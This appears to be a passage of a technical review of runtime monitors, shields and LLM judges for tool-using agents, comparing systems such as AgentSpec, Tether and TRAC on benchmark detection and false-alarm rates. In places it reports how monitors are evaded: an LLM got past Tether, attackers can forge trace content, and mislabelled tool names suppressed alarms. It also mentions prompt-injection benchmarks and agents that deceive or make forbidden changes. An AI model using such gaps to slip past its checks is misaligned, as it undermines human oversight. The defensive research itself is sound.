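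Leaving things out is also the main way to limit the number of states, which multiplies with every new object or sensor. Because of this growth, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), which builds shields from data, is limited to discrete states or continuous ones with few dimensions. Jansen and colleagues reduced one PAC-MAN maze from about 10^50 states to 10^12 by ignoring which dots the player had eaten, since the dots affect the score but not the danger. They then treated the ghosts separately and looked only ten steps ahead, which left many smaller models of about a million states each. Rodríguez and Sánchez likewise chose not to compute a complete controller for their robot, because a finite model can't capture real terrain and contact with the ground.

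These replies address the model's size better than its accuracy. A smaller model is easier to analyse, but it still has to include every danger. If the model is learned from data, the agent can still have accidents during training. Probability ranges, like contracts that hold with a stated probability, make the uncertainty explicit. But Brorholt and colleagues assume a complete list of possible outcomes, and an outcome missing from that list gets no range.

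## What do runtime monitors catch in tool-using agents?

Most runtime monitors for tool-using agents check each call against rules and a record of the session, without the look-ahead model that a shield needs. In published tests, they caught 24% to 100% of attacks or hazards. The highest figures come from tests in which the researchers wrote or tuned the rules on the same kind of cases.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

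An agent runs in a loop: the LLM proposes a call, the surrounding software executes it, and the result goes back to the LLM. A monitor runs just before each call is executed. Suppose a rule limits refunds to a total of $100 per session, and the agent has already refunded $50. It now proposes a refund of $60.

1. Event: the software passes the tool's name and arguments to the monitor, here a refund of $60.
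2. State: the monitor looks up what it has stored from earlier steps, here the $50 total.
3. Verdict: the new total would be $110, so the call would break the rule.
4. Response: the monitor blocks the call and tells the LLM why. Some monitors can also ask a person or substitute another action.

When the monitor blocks a refund, the stored total has to stay at $50. If the monitor counted the rejected refund, it would wrongly block a later $40 refund. ContrAgent, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues built, therefore removes rejected calls from its record. The check uses no language model, so it is fast, taking 0.16 milliseconds per call in one of their tests.

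### AgentSpec's rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for such rules. This one covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to make a transfer, the monitor checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, the user has to confirm the transfer. The end of a task or a change in the surroundings, such as a car detecting a pedestrian, can also trigger a check. Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the LLM reconsider.

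A short program checks each rule, so a rule is only as good as its program. For example, a household robot's check on pouring uses a list of things that may get wet. The list includes houseplants but not laptops, so the robot can water a plant but must stop before pouring water on a laptop.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules in three settings. In the first, they gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. By their counts, the agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% fits these counts if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. The researchers, acting as the user, then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless.

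In the second setting, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions without a guard, depending on the type of hazard, and none with AgentSpec. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the third setting, a simulated car obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken it.

The researchers wrote the coding and household rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks. The driving rules came from the same project as the driving scenarios. These results show that the language can express the necessary rules and that the monitor enforces them, but not whether anyone would have thought of those rules beforehand.

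Wang and colleagues came closer to testing that in a further experiment, where OpenAI's o1 model wrote the coding and household rules after seeing a tenth of the cases. They then tested the rules on the rest. The rules flagged 87% of the risky code. For the household robot, they caught 71% of the dangerous tasks, and 96% of the alarms were correct. One rule failed to flag putting a kettle full of wine on a stove, and another banned all pouring. For the car, o1 had no examples to learn from, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

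### Tether's proofs about a whole policy

A long list of rules can have gaps that nobody notices. Tether, a shell-command monitor by Sistla and colleagues, addresses this by proving properties of the policy as a whole.

Tether translates what a command does into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. Its state consists of the labels on files, network addresses and the agent's context, plus the agent's privilege level. Every allowed action updates the state in a fixed way, while a blocked action leaves it unchanged.

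The policy used in the tests has 24 rules plus many exceptions. Sistla and colleagues wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved seven properties that hold for sequences of allowed actions of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context if there was none at the start. Only reading a resource and receiving data from the network add to what the agent has read, and the policy forbids both if the source is labelled secret. No single allowed action can raise the context's label to "secret", so no sequence of them can either.

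The proof is about these abstract actions, so if Tether overlooks a copy that a command makes, the label on the new file will be wrong and the proof won't help. Sistla and colleagues looked for such gaps by running randomly generated file operations and having an LLM try to get past the monitor. The LLM succeeded in 40% of its attempts against the first version and in none against the third.

They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents and compared Tether with Auto Mode, an LLM judge that reviews commands in Anthropic's Claude Code:

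| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

With the policy in its instructions, the judge raised fewer false alarms than Tether but missed 37 attacks. It also sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

The 344 attacks include only those in which Tether can trace and model every action. Of the other runs that the researchers could replay, 28% on one benchmark and 22% on the other would require someone to judge the content, for example whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. A further 36% and 72% involve background processes or databases, which Tether can block or refer to the user but can't yet analyse. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by running it repeatedly on benchmark traces,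 so the 100% may not carry over to attacks of a different kind.

In 50 of the 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected system file without being asked to, often while installing software. Another 17 came from commands that read secret files incidentally, such as a search of the whole disk. Real attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand is an attack, a false alarm rate of 4.7% means Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for every attack it stops.

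### Five general rules

Fitting rules to each application takes work, so a few rules that suit any agent would be useful. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five such rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They fed recorded runs from existing benchmarks to MonPoly, an established monitoring program, and did not run any agents.

The rules are in metric first-order temporal logic, which extends temporal logic with variables for data and with time limits. All five have the same form:

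```
always, for every action a:
    destructive(a)  →  approved(a) at some earlier point
```

The other four replace "destructive" with disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out, and changing a device or its settings.

A script first sorts the calls by keywords in the tools' names. For example, it labels a call destructive if the name contains "delete" and an approval if it contains "confirm". In one recorded run, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a confirmation tool and then deletes something. The first two calls match no keyword, so the log contains only an approval followed by a destructive action. The monitor raises no alarm, but it would have if the agent had skipped the confirmation.

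The main results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents with hidden instructions, and STAC, a set of attacks in which each tool call looks harmless until the last. R-Judge is a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

| Recorded runs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, harmless runs | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |
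| STAC, attacks | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe | 301 | 71 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe | 270 | 44 (16.3%) |

The AgentDojo runs in the table come from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across 22 models, the rules flagged between 48% and 92% of successful attacks and between 17% and 35% of harmless runs. STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. The rules did badly on R-Judge because most of its unsafe records contain harmful content, such as bad advice, rather than harmful types of action.

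The AgentDojo average hides large differences between its four settings:

| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Messaging | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The rules have their highest detection rate in banking, but they barely distinguish attacks from harmless runs there, because attackers and customers both want to move money. The detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate shows how much an alarm raises the odds that a run is an attack. That factor is only 1.2 in banking, compared with about 4 in messaging. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could help select runs for people to review, but flag too many harmless ones to block calls automatically.

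### How early the warning came

To prevent harm, an alarm has to come no later than the harmful call. Kekatos and colleagues measured when the first one occurred:

| First alarm | AgentDojo, successful attacks | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 1,012 (52.4%) | 57 (11.8%) |
| At that call | 342 (17.7%) | 297 (61.5%) |
| Never | 577 (29.9%) | 129 (26.7%) |

An alarm at the harmful call is still in time if the monitor can block it. When the alarm came earlier on AgentDojo, the median lead was one call. Few STAC attacks triggered an early alarm, because the benchmark puts the harmful action at the end. (Seven triggered one early but not at the last step, which is why the first two rows add up to 354 instead of 347.)

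The 52.4% figure probably overstates how often the monitor detected an attack in advance. Certain types of action trigger the rules, and the user's own task may include one of those types. If a customer asks for a legitimate payment and the agent later makes a fraudulent one, the legitimate payment triggers the first alarm.

### Three monitors, one answer

Kekatos and colleagues also checked the STAC result with two other programs, VeriMon and DejaVu. Both reported 347 violations, the same number as MonPoly. VeriMon is a version of MonPoly's core with a machine-checked proof of correctness, so it isn't a fully independent check. DejaVu is a separate program that uses a different algorithm.

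All the programs received the same events and rules, and a formula has only one correct verdict on a given log, so they had to agree if they worked properly. Their agreement is good evidence that they evaluated the rules correctly. But it can't show that an alarm means an attack, because they all relied on the same script to decide which calls were risky and which were approvals.

On AgentDojo, an early version of that script searched for "ack", short for "acknowledge", and found it in the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. It therefore counted inviting a user to Slack as an approval, which suppressed every later alarm in that run. Even a perfect monitor would have repeated this error. The detection rate on AgentDojo was 61.6% before the researchers corrected this and a similar mistake.

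The logs also contain almost no approvals. The script found none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs and found them in only 6 of the 483 STAC attacks. If nothing ever counts as approved, the condition for an alarm becomes much simpler:

```
destructive(a) and no earlier approved(a)   =   destructive(a)
```

The rule no longer depends on history, and a list of risky tool names would give the same verdicts. MonPoly raised an alarm at 347 of the 357 entries in the STAC log, so a program that flagged every entry would have differed from MonPoly on only ten.

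Better record-keeping wouldn't fix this for AgentDojo, because its user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve what the agent later proposes. In τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark from the airline example, users gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. An approval rule would have something to check there, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the rule would catch.

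### Rules that use more of the record

The AgentDojo logs do contain some useful history, such as the people a customer has paid before. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a narrower rule that raises an alarm only if the payee does not appear in earlier account data. Compared with the general rule on money, it reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The banking figures in the earlier table are higher because they combine all five rules. A similar rule for emails to unknown recipients reduced false alarms from 7 to 5 of 46 runs, and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. An attacker who can write the trace content that a check relies on may be able to evade the check.

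None of the three benchmarks records when events happened, so the researchers tested time limits on logs they wrote themselves. Under a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. The test shows that the monitor handles time correctly, but it does not measure how often agents break such rules.

Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs from 22 models using rules that contain much more information, listing the legitimate recipients and other targets for each task. Attacks succeeded in 18.0% of the original runs and in 5.3% with the monitor, which wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless runs. The monitor therefore reduced successful attacks by about 71%, close to the share that the five general rules flagged, but with far fewer false alarms. However, the lists come partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which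 a monitor in real use wouldn't have. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so the monitor had nothing to block.

### How far to trust the percentages

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and graded the evidence for nine principal claims about planning agents and their safeguards. They used GRADE, a system from medicine. Each claim started at "High" and lost a level for each of four problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. Seven of the nine claims ended at "Very Low", the bottom grade, which means that more and larger studies would likely find a substantially different figure from the one reported.

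The other two claims were rated "Moderate", meaning that the figure is probably close to the true value. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and the other is that LLMs write grammatically valid temporal formulas more than 90% of the time. Neither is about how much a monitor catches. The grading was fairly generous, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low".

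Dantas and colleagues gave a "Very Low" grade to the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains, which is based on two systems, including AgentSpec. A later test supports their caution. When He and colleagues compared AgentSpec with Soteria, AgentSpec let violations through in every setting.

The review's search ended in May 2026, too early to include Tether or the replay study. Their percentages would probably also get a low grade under the same criteria, because each comes from a single study of recorded runs, in which the agent can't react to being blocked. Kekatos and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 29.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0% to 37.8%. That interval accounts only for the uncertainty from the small number of harmless runs. When they tried other ways of sorting the tools into risky types, the rate ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

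These grades apply to measured rates, and a proof about a policy doesn't depend on the benchmark. Sistla and colleagues' proof that secret data stays out of the agent's context holds for that policy on any task, provided the labels and the tracing are right. The 4.7% false-alarm rate may differ on other tasks, so anyone using Tether for other work would have to measure it again.

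## Should a learned judge give the verdict or only label the facts?

A language model can read a whole trace and judge whether the agent complied, or it can label which facts hold at each step and leave the verdict to a logical procedure. In published comparisons, labelling did better than direct verdicts on rules about order, sums and dates. It helps much less with rules about meaning, such as a ban on misleading customers, because labelling a statement as misleading already requires the whole judgement.

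### One session, two kinds of prompt

Suppose an agent is allowed to send a customer's address to partner firms, but must stop permanently once the customer withdraws consent. The agent sends the address to a delivery firm. The customer writes, "Please don't pass my details on any more." The agent apologises, then sends the address to an insurer.

A judge receives the whole session and the rule in English. To get the verdict right, it has to recognise that the customer withdrew consent and connect this with an action two steps later. A labeller only has to say, at each step, whether the customer withdrew consent and whether the agent exported customer data. A program keeps track of the answers and applies the rule.

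Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, built a monitor called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance) around such a labeller. Its labelling function takes the session so far and returns the listed facts that are true at the current step. An LLM can do this job, but so can a classifier, a person or ordinary code. The rule itself is an LTL formula:

```
always ( withdraw → always (not export) )
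```

After each step, TRAC rewrites the formula into one that describes what the rest of the session must satisfy. This technique is called progression, and its main rules are short:

```
a fact p      becomes   true if the labeller reported p, otherwise false
always A      becomes   (A rewritten)  and  always A
eventually A  becomes   (A rewritten)  or   eventually A
A until B     becomes   (B rewritten)  or   ( (A rewritten) and (A until B) )
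```

If the formula simplifies to "false", the verdict is "violated", and if it simplifies to "true", the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise the rule is still undecided.

At step 2 of the example, the labeller reports a withdrawal and no export, so the formula becomes:

```
( true → ( true and always (not export) ) )
    and  always ( withdraw → always (not export) )
```

The first line simplifies to "always (not export)". The second line then adds nothing, because any session without further exports satisfies it anyway. The whole session looks like this:

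| Step | Event | Facts reported | Formula for the rest of the session | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent sends the address to a delivery firm | export | always (withdraw → always (not export)) | undecided |
| 2 | Customer asks the agent to stop | withdraw | always (not export) | undecided |
| 3 | Agent apologises | none | always (not export) | undecided |
| 4 | Agent sends the address to an insurer | export | false | violated |

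If the labeller misses the withdrawal at step 2, the formula keeps its original form, the export at step 4 doesn't violate it, and the final verdict is "undecided" instead of "violated", even though the logic was applied correctly. The labeller can also make the opposite error. If the customer had only asked which firms had the address and the labeller reported a withdrawal, TRAC would flag step 4 in a session that broke no rule.

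TRAC also records each step where the formula changed. Here those are steps 2 and 4, the two a reviewer needs to read to see what went wrong.

### What the theorem covers

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labelling function never reports a false fact or omits a relevant one. Under that condition, if TRAC returns "violated", no continuation of the session can satisfy the rule, and if it returns "satisfied", no continuation can break it. An LLM labeller makes mistakes, so in practice the theorem covers only the reasoning from the labels.

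Even with perfect labels, TRAC can remain undecided when the outcome is already certain. Suppose one rule requires the agent to export the data eventually and another forbids it from ever doing so. No session can satisfy both, but until the agent exports something, every rewriting step returns the same pair of rules. Alamdari and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such cases rarely occur in real specifications.

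Because one wrong label can settle a verdict permanently, they also built a version that restarts with the original formula after each verdict. Restarting lets the monitor count repeated violations but erases its record of earlier steps. In the example, a third export at step 5 would pass because the monitor no longer has a record of the withdrawal.

### TRAC against judges

For the main comparison, Alamdari and colleagues had several LLM agents produce action logs in three text-based environments. The first is a delivery puzzle with a truck, 20 packages and 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. The second is a simulated kitchen, where an agent that takes an item must examine it in the next step. The third is a simulated science lab, where the agent must measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

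They then audited the logs in four ways, with 40 runs for each:

- A judge received the log and the rules in English.
- A judge also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule.
- A judge received the examples and the correct facts at every step.
- An LLM labelled the facts, and the restarting version of TRAC computed the verdicts.

The score was F1, which falls when a method misses violations or raises false alarms. TRAC with an LLM labeller scored highest in all three environments. TRAC with small labelling models matched or beat much larger models acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

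Judges that received the correct facts didn't have to recognise anything themselves, but their scores didn't reliably improve. Their main difficulty therefore seems to have been connecting events over time.

The labellers' accuracy was 98% to 99% in the lab and 87% to 99% in the kitchen, but only 77% to 79% in the delivery puzzle. All six models, from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell within that last range, so a stronger model would probably not have helped. One possible cause is that some facts, such as whether a space in the truck is free, depend on earlier actions and can't be determined from the current one alone.

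Two features of the experiment favour TRAC. The answer key came from running TRAC with perfect labels, so a judge lost points whenever its reading of a rule differed from TRAC's. For example, one rule allows the agent to load a package at most once. With the usual encoding of that rule, the monitor flags the second loading, restarts, and treats the third as the first. A judge that flagged the third loading, following the rule's plain English meaning, would be marked wrong. The judges also had no external tools, so they couldn't write a short program to check the order of events.

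### Gaps of up to 1,000 steps

To test reasoning about time separately from labelling, Alamdari and colleagues also generated artificial traces that are trivial to label. A typical step contains a red oval, the number 19 and a deer. The simple rule requires one event to be followed by another at some later step. The complex rule is a branching tree of such sequences with 16 possible paths. Half the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50%. Alamdari and colleagues did not test TRAC on these traces because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct.

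The gap between the two events ranged from 1 step to 1,000. With the simple rule, smaller models began to lose accuracy at a gap of about 10 and fell almost to chance, while frontier models stayed accurate. With the complex rule, the frontier models declined too. Raising the number of rules from 1 to 20, or adding irrelevant objects to each step, had a similar effect. Rewriting the rule in more precise English, or adding the LTL formula, didn't reliably help.

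The exact thresholds mean little. The traces grew longer along with the gap, so the test can't separate the effect of distance from that of length. The test with several complex rules has a similar problem, because the gap grew from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five. The strongest models in the study, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and newer models can probably handle longer traces and harder rules. But a program can already apply the formula to a trace of any length with almost no computation, so there is little reason to use a model for that step.

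Alamdari and colleagues also used TRAC to prevent violations. Their monitor sampled possible continuations three steps ahead and intervened if a violation looked likely. It could choose the best of five proposed actions, add an English version of the remaining formula to the agent's prompt, or switch to a copy of the model that had been told only to follow the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. This test is fairly lenient, because only one of the three methods had to work for each combination.

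### Sums and dates

The same division of labour can help with rules that don't involve long sequences. In an example from *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel booking that starts on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The total of $750 is within budget, but the hotel booking starts a day early. FormalJudge has an LLM break the request into small questions and extract the answers from the trace, using ordinary code where the data are already structured. Dafny, the program verifier that Soteria also uses, then computes the verdict.

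Zhou and colleagues compared this with judges that read the whole trace, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. Averaged over seven agents, their accuracy figures are:

| What the benchmark tests | Judge alone | Judge with a structured record | Judge that can run Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 60% | 65% | 66% | 76% |
| The user's constraints | 66% | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| Deception by the agent | 65% | 74% | 75% | 94% |

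FormalJudge had the highest accuracy for every agent on all three benchmarks. However, "accuracy" here means agreement with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had read the full trace three times. The reference labels therefore come from models judging whole traces, the method the paper calls unreliable. On its own, Opus 4.5 matched the majority vote on only 60% of the cases about harmful actions, even though it supplied a third of the votes.

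The advantage over Python more likely comes from asking smaller questions than from the solver's mathematical guarantees, the explanation Zhou and colleagues give. In a finished trace, every fact has a fixed value, so any correct program would reach the same verdict from the same facts. Most of the remaining errors came from the LLM, which sometimes chose the wrong questions or extracted the wrong answers.

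In *VerAct*, Nguyen also found that models struggle with time and arithmetic. When LLMs verified their own actions, performance fell by 41%. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of the drop to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic errors. A symbolic checker in the same role allowed no violations of the encoded constraints.

### How accurate are judges of whole plans?

Judges tend to do well when the question is specific and the record is short. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on long tasks, gave its automated evaluator a safety criterion written for each case. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 210 records, and the evaluator disagreed with them on only 8 of those. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports strong agreement between judges and people on narrow questions about coding agents, such as which files an agent read. The judges struggled to decide whether the agent had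 followed its instructions, because this required tracking every action through a long log.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, gives the best evidence for judges. He inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk, most of them about six steps long. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the correct run's. A 14-billion-parameter model told to check each step flagged all 200 and none of 100 correct runs. The same model couldn't tell these faulty runs from correct ones when it saw only the request and the reply. A judge can therefore be very reliable on short traces with a clear procedure. However, an 8-billion-parameter model with the same instructions flagged every correct run.

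Plans with interacting constraints are harder to judge. *Guardian Angels in the Wild*, a study from an ICLR 2026 workshop, used 200 scenarios involving self-driving cars, automated insulin delivery, home devices and meetings. LLM judges agreed with people on the easy tasks but systematically overrated plans in the hard, safety-critical ones. The study recommends basing evaluation on simulators that check whether a plan is safe and feasible. For household robots, *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) found that o4-mini caught 80% of the faults in a single pass, and 93% of its alarms were correct. DeepSeek-R1 raised no false alarms but missed 32% of the faults.

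Judges can also be lenient about completed actions. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 episodes of the airline and shop tasks from *τ²-Bench*, and two people labelled 120 of them. In 11 of these, the agent had changed a record when the policy required it to refuse. The table shows how often different checkers passed these episodes, and how often they failed the 55 that people had marked as correct in every respect:

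| Checker | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Two-fact check | 0 | 2 |

With the policy in hand, the stronger judge caught every forbidden change but also rejected most of the good work. The two-fact check compares whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. It had an unfair advantage because the first fact came from the benchmark's answer key. It still missed 25 episodes in which the task called for a change but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

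A judge can give consistent answers that people disagree with, so it needs to be checked against human labels. Im's main judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%. The judge that Mishra and colleagues had used for four flight-booking policies agreed with itself more than 90% of the time but with human labels only 39.6% of the time, although the two human annotators disagreed on only one of 208 cases. The judge flagged 77% of cases as violations, compared with 20% for people, and every flag on the rule requiring explicit confirmation was wrong. These results show that a narrow question doesn't guarantee a good label, since each question covered one policy and one part of a conversation, much like a labelling task.

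High agreement can also be misleading when most cases get the same verdict. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a formal check of whether tool results supported an agent's answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the check accepted 20.9%, so two unrelated checkers with those rates would have agreed about 75% of the time.

Human annotators also sometimes disagree, which limits how well any judge can score. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators gave the same safety label to 80.0% of 160 episodes, and GPT-5.4 matched individual human labels 78.1% of the time. Im's annotators agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of episodes at first, and in 74% after meeting to align their criteria. None of the four automatic methods that Im ran on every episode beat a rule that always answered "compliant".

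### When the label is the verdict

The airline policy's ban on subjective comments could be written as:

```
always ( not subjective_comment )
```

TRAC can monitor this formula, but the entire task is deciding whether a comment is subjective, and the logic only records that a violation occurred. If a rule like this has no checkable proxy, a model usually has to judge the text, because an automated agent works too fast for a person to do it.

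*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, uses deterministic checks where it can and has GPT-5.6 Sol judge matters such as the content of required disclosures and whether the agent promised an outcome it couldn't support. The judge must assess each requirement separately and cite the event that supports its finding, so that a person can check it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) also uses a judge to detect invented policies, because a list of expected actions can't reveal them. A manual review of 150 of the judge's assessments, covering this and other kinds of error, found that 89.3% were correct.

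A judge can be unreliable even where it is the only option. Mohammadi added an invented promise to the agent's reply in 50 runs. His rule-based checker, which doesn't read the reply, missed all 50. The judge that had done so well on the other faults caught 9, nearly all of which contained the same invented sentence.

A judge may also be the only option when nobody has listed the hazards in advance, because it can flag a hazard that no rule mentions, while a labeller reports only the facts specified for it. In *DailySafe* (2026), which covers everyday conversations with images, Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety decisions in 269 of 300 cases. The reviewers re-examined each disagreement, which may have raised that number.

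Computer-use agents are a harder test. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) asked models to classify an agent's next action as appropriate, irrelevant or unsafe, given only the user's request and the current screen. The best model was right on 79.9% of 324 actions. They then used that model to guard an agent through 45 complete tasks with hidden hazards, such as files that a careless shortcut would overwrite. The agent finished 17 tasks unsafely without the guard and 15 with it. In the single-action test, the model had also been substantially less accurate on actions taken from tasks of this kind.

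## When does a learned judge weaken the guarantee?

A learned judge weakens a verifier's guarantee if a mistake by the judge alone can let a forbidden plan through. This depends more on the judge's role than on its accuracy. Even an excellent judge removes the guarantee if it can approve plans alone. If the judge can only reject plans, the guarantee stays intact however poor the judge is.

Suppose a sound verifier checks every plan, so no accepted plan can violate the specification as long as the environment model and the facts are right. A judge can join this system in five roles:

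| The judge's role | What remains of the guarantee | What a mistake by the judge can do |
|---|---|---|
| Veto plans that the verifier accepted | All of it, if stopping is safe | Block a good plan |
| Choose among plans that the verifier accepted | All of it | Favour a plan with a hazard that no rule covers |
| Accept plans alone, or overrule the verifier | None of it | Let a forbidden plan through |
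| Label the facts | It holds if the labels are right | Cause a wrong verdict in one session |
| Write the specification or environment model | It holds if the translation is right | Cause the same wrong verdict in every session |

### A judge that can only reject plans

If the judge has a veto, the agent may execute a plan only when both the verifier and the judge accept it. Every plan that runs has passed the verifier, so the proof still applies, even if the judge answers at random.

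Requiring a judge's approval as well as the verifier's means rejecting more safe plans. If the verifier accepts 90% of safe plans and the judge accepts 95% of those, only 85.5% get through. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a similar effect in the records of a coding agent that worked on real software issues. With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 32.5% of them when nothing checked its patch, but 25.1% when an LLM had to approve the patch first, because the LLM rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again.

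A veto can also do harm in the middle of a plan. When the robot has two free cells ahead of it and is moving at speed 2, the shield permits only slowing to 1, so a judge that vetoes this action leaves the robot with no safe move. Similarly, if a rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, a judge that blocks the read causes a violation. Vetoing the whole plan before execution avoids this problem, as long as doing nothing is safe. If the judge can veto actions during execution, the designer can exempt a fallback action, such as emergency braking, from the veto.

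### A judge that chooses among accepted plans

A verifier may accept several plans for the same task, and a judge can then pick one. The chosen plan satisfies the specification because all the candidates do. But for anything the specification doesn't cover, the outcome depends on the judge's scores.

Suppose 5% of the plans the verifier accepts contain a hazard that no rule covers, and the judge scores those plans highest, perhaps because they are shorter. A random choice among accepted plans would be hazardous 5% of the time. If the judge picks from 16 accepted plans, it chooses a hazardous one whenever the 16 include at least one, which happens 56% of the time. Using the judge therefore makes a hazardous choice about eleven times as likely, even though every candidate passed verification.

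Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a milder version of this effect on programming problems, using a small model that both wrote and judged the programs. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that passed hidden tests. When the judge chose from 16 programs per problem, the gap grew to 59 points. The chosen programs passed the tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% when there was only one program, so almost all of the apparent improvement came from the judge's mistakes.

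Ranking answers by score can work well on one kind of task and poorly on another. In Iyengar's data, submitting the answer with the highest combined score from many weak judges and reward models (models trained to score answers) solved 86% to 93% of problems on a mathematics benchmark, while choosing at random among the answers that LLM judges accepted solved about 81%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this method was right only 43% of the time, less often than a single call to one judge.

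### A judge that can accept plans alone

If the judge's approval is enough to execute a plan, the guarantee is gone and only an error rate remains. What matters to the user is the share of accepted plans that are unsafe. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are safe, *t* the rate at which the judge accepts safe plans, and *f* the rate at which it accepts unsafe ones. Of all proposals, the judge correctly accepts a share *tp* and wrongly accepts a share *f*(1 − *p*), so:

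```
unsafe share of accepted plans  =  f(1 − p) / ( tp + f(1 − p) )
```

If a judge accepts 95% of safe plans and 5% of unsafe ones, and 70% of proposals are safe, then out of 1,000 proposals it accepts 665 safe plans and 15 unsafe ones, so 2.2% of the accepted plans are unsafe. With a worse planner, whose proposals are safe only 20% of the time, the same judge accepts 190 safe plans and 40 unsafe ones, and the unsafe share rises to 17%. A sound verifier accepts no plans that violate the specification, however bad the planner is.

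If each accepted plan has a 2.2% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, and an agent executes 50 of them, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 1 − 0.978^50, or about 67%.

A designer may want the judge to overrule the verifier only when the verifier is too strict. Suppose that 70 of 100 proposals are safe, and a sound but incomplete verifier accepts 60 of these and rejects everything else. The 40 rejected plans then include 10 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones. On average, the same judge would approve 9.5 of the safe plans and 1.5 of the unsafe ones, so about 14% of its overrides would be unsafe. The rate is high because the verifier has already accepted most of the safe plans. Accepting plans automatically after repeated rejections would be even worse, since 75% of the rejected plans are unsafe.

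### Trying again until the judge accepts

In a generate-and-test loop with a sound verifier, extra attempts can't produce a violation. With a judge, each attempt has a chance *tp* of ending in a safe acceptance and a chance *f*(1 − *p*) of ending in an unsafe one. The ratio between the two is the same on every attempt, so resampling makes an acceptance more likely but can't lower the unsafe share. For the planner that is right 20% of the time:

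| Attempts allowed | Safe plan accepted | Unsafe plan accepted | No plan accepted | Unsafe share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 4% | 77% | 17% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% | 46% | 17% |
| 10 | 77% | 16% | 7% | 17% |

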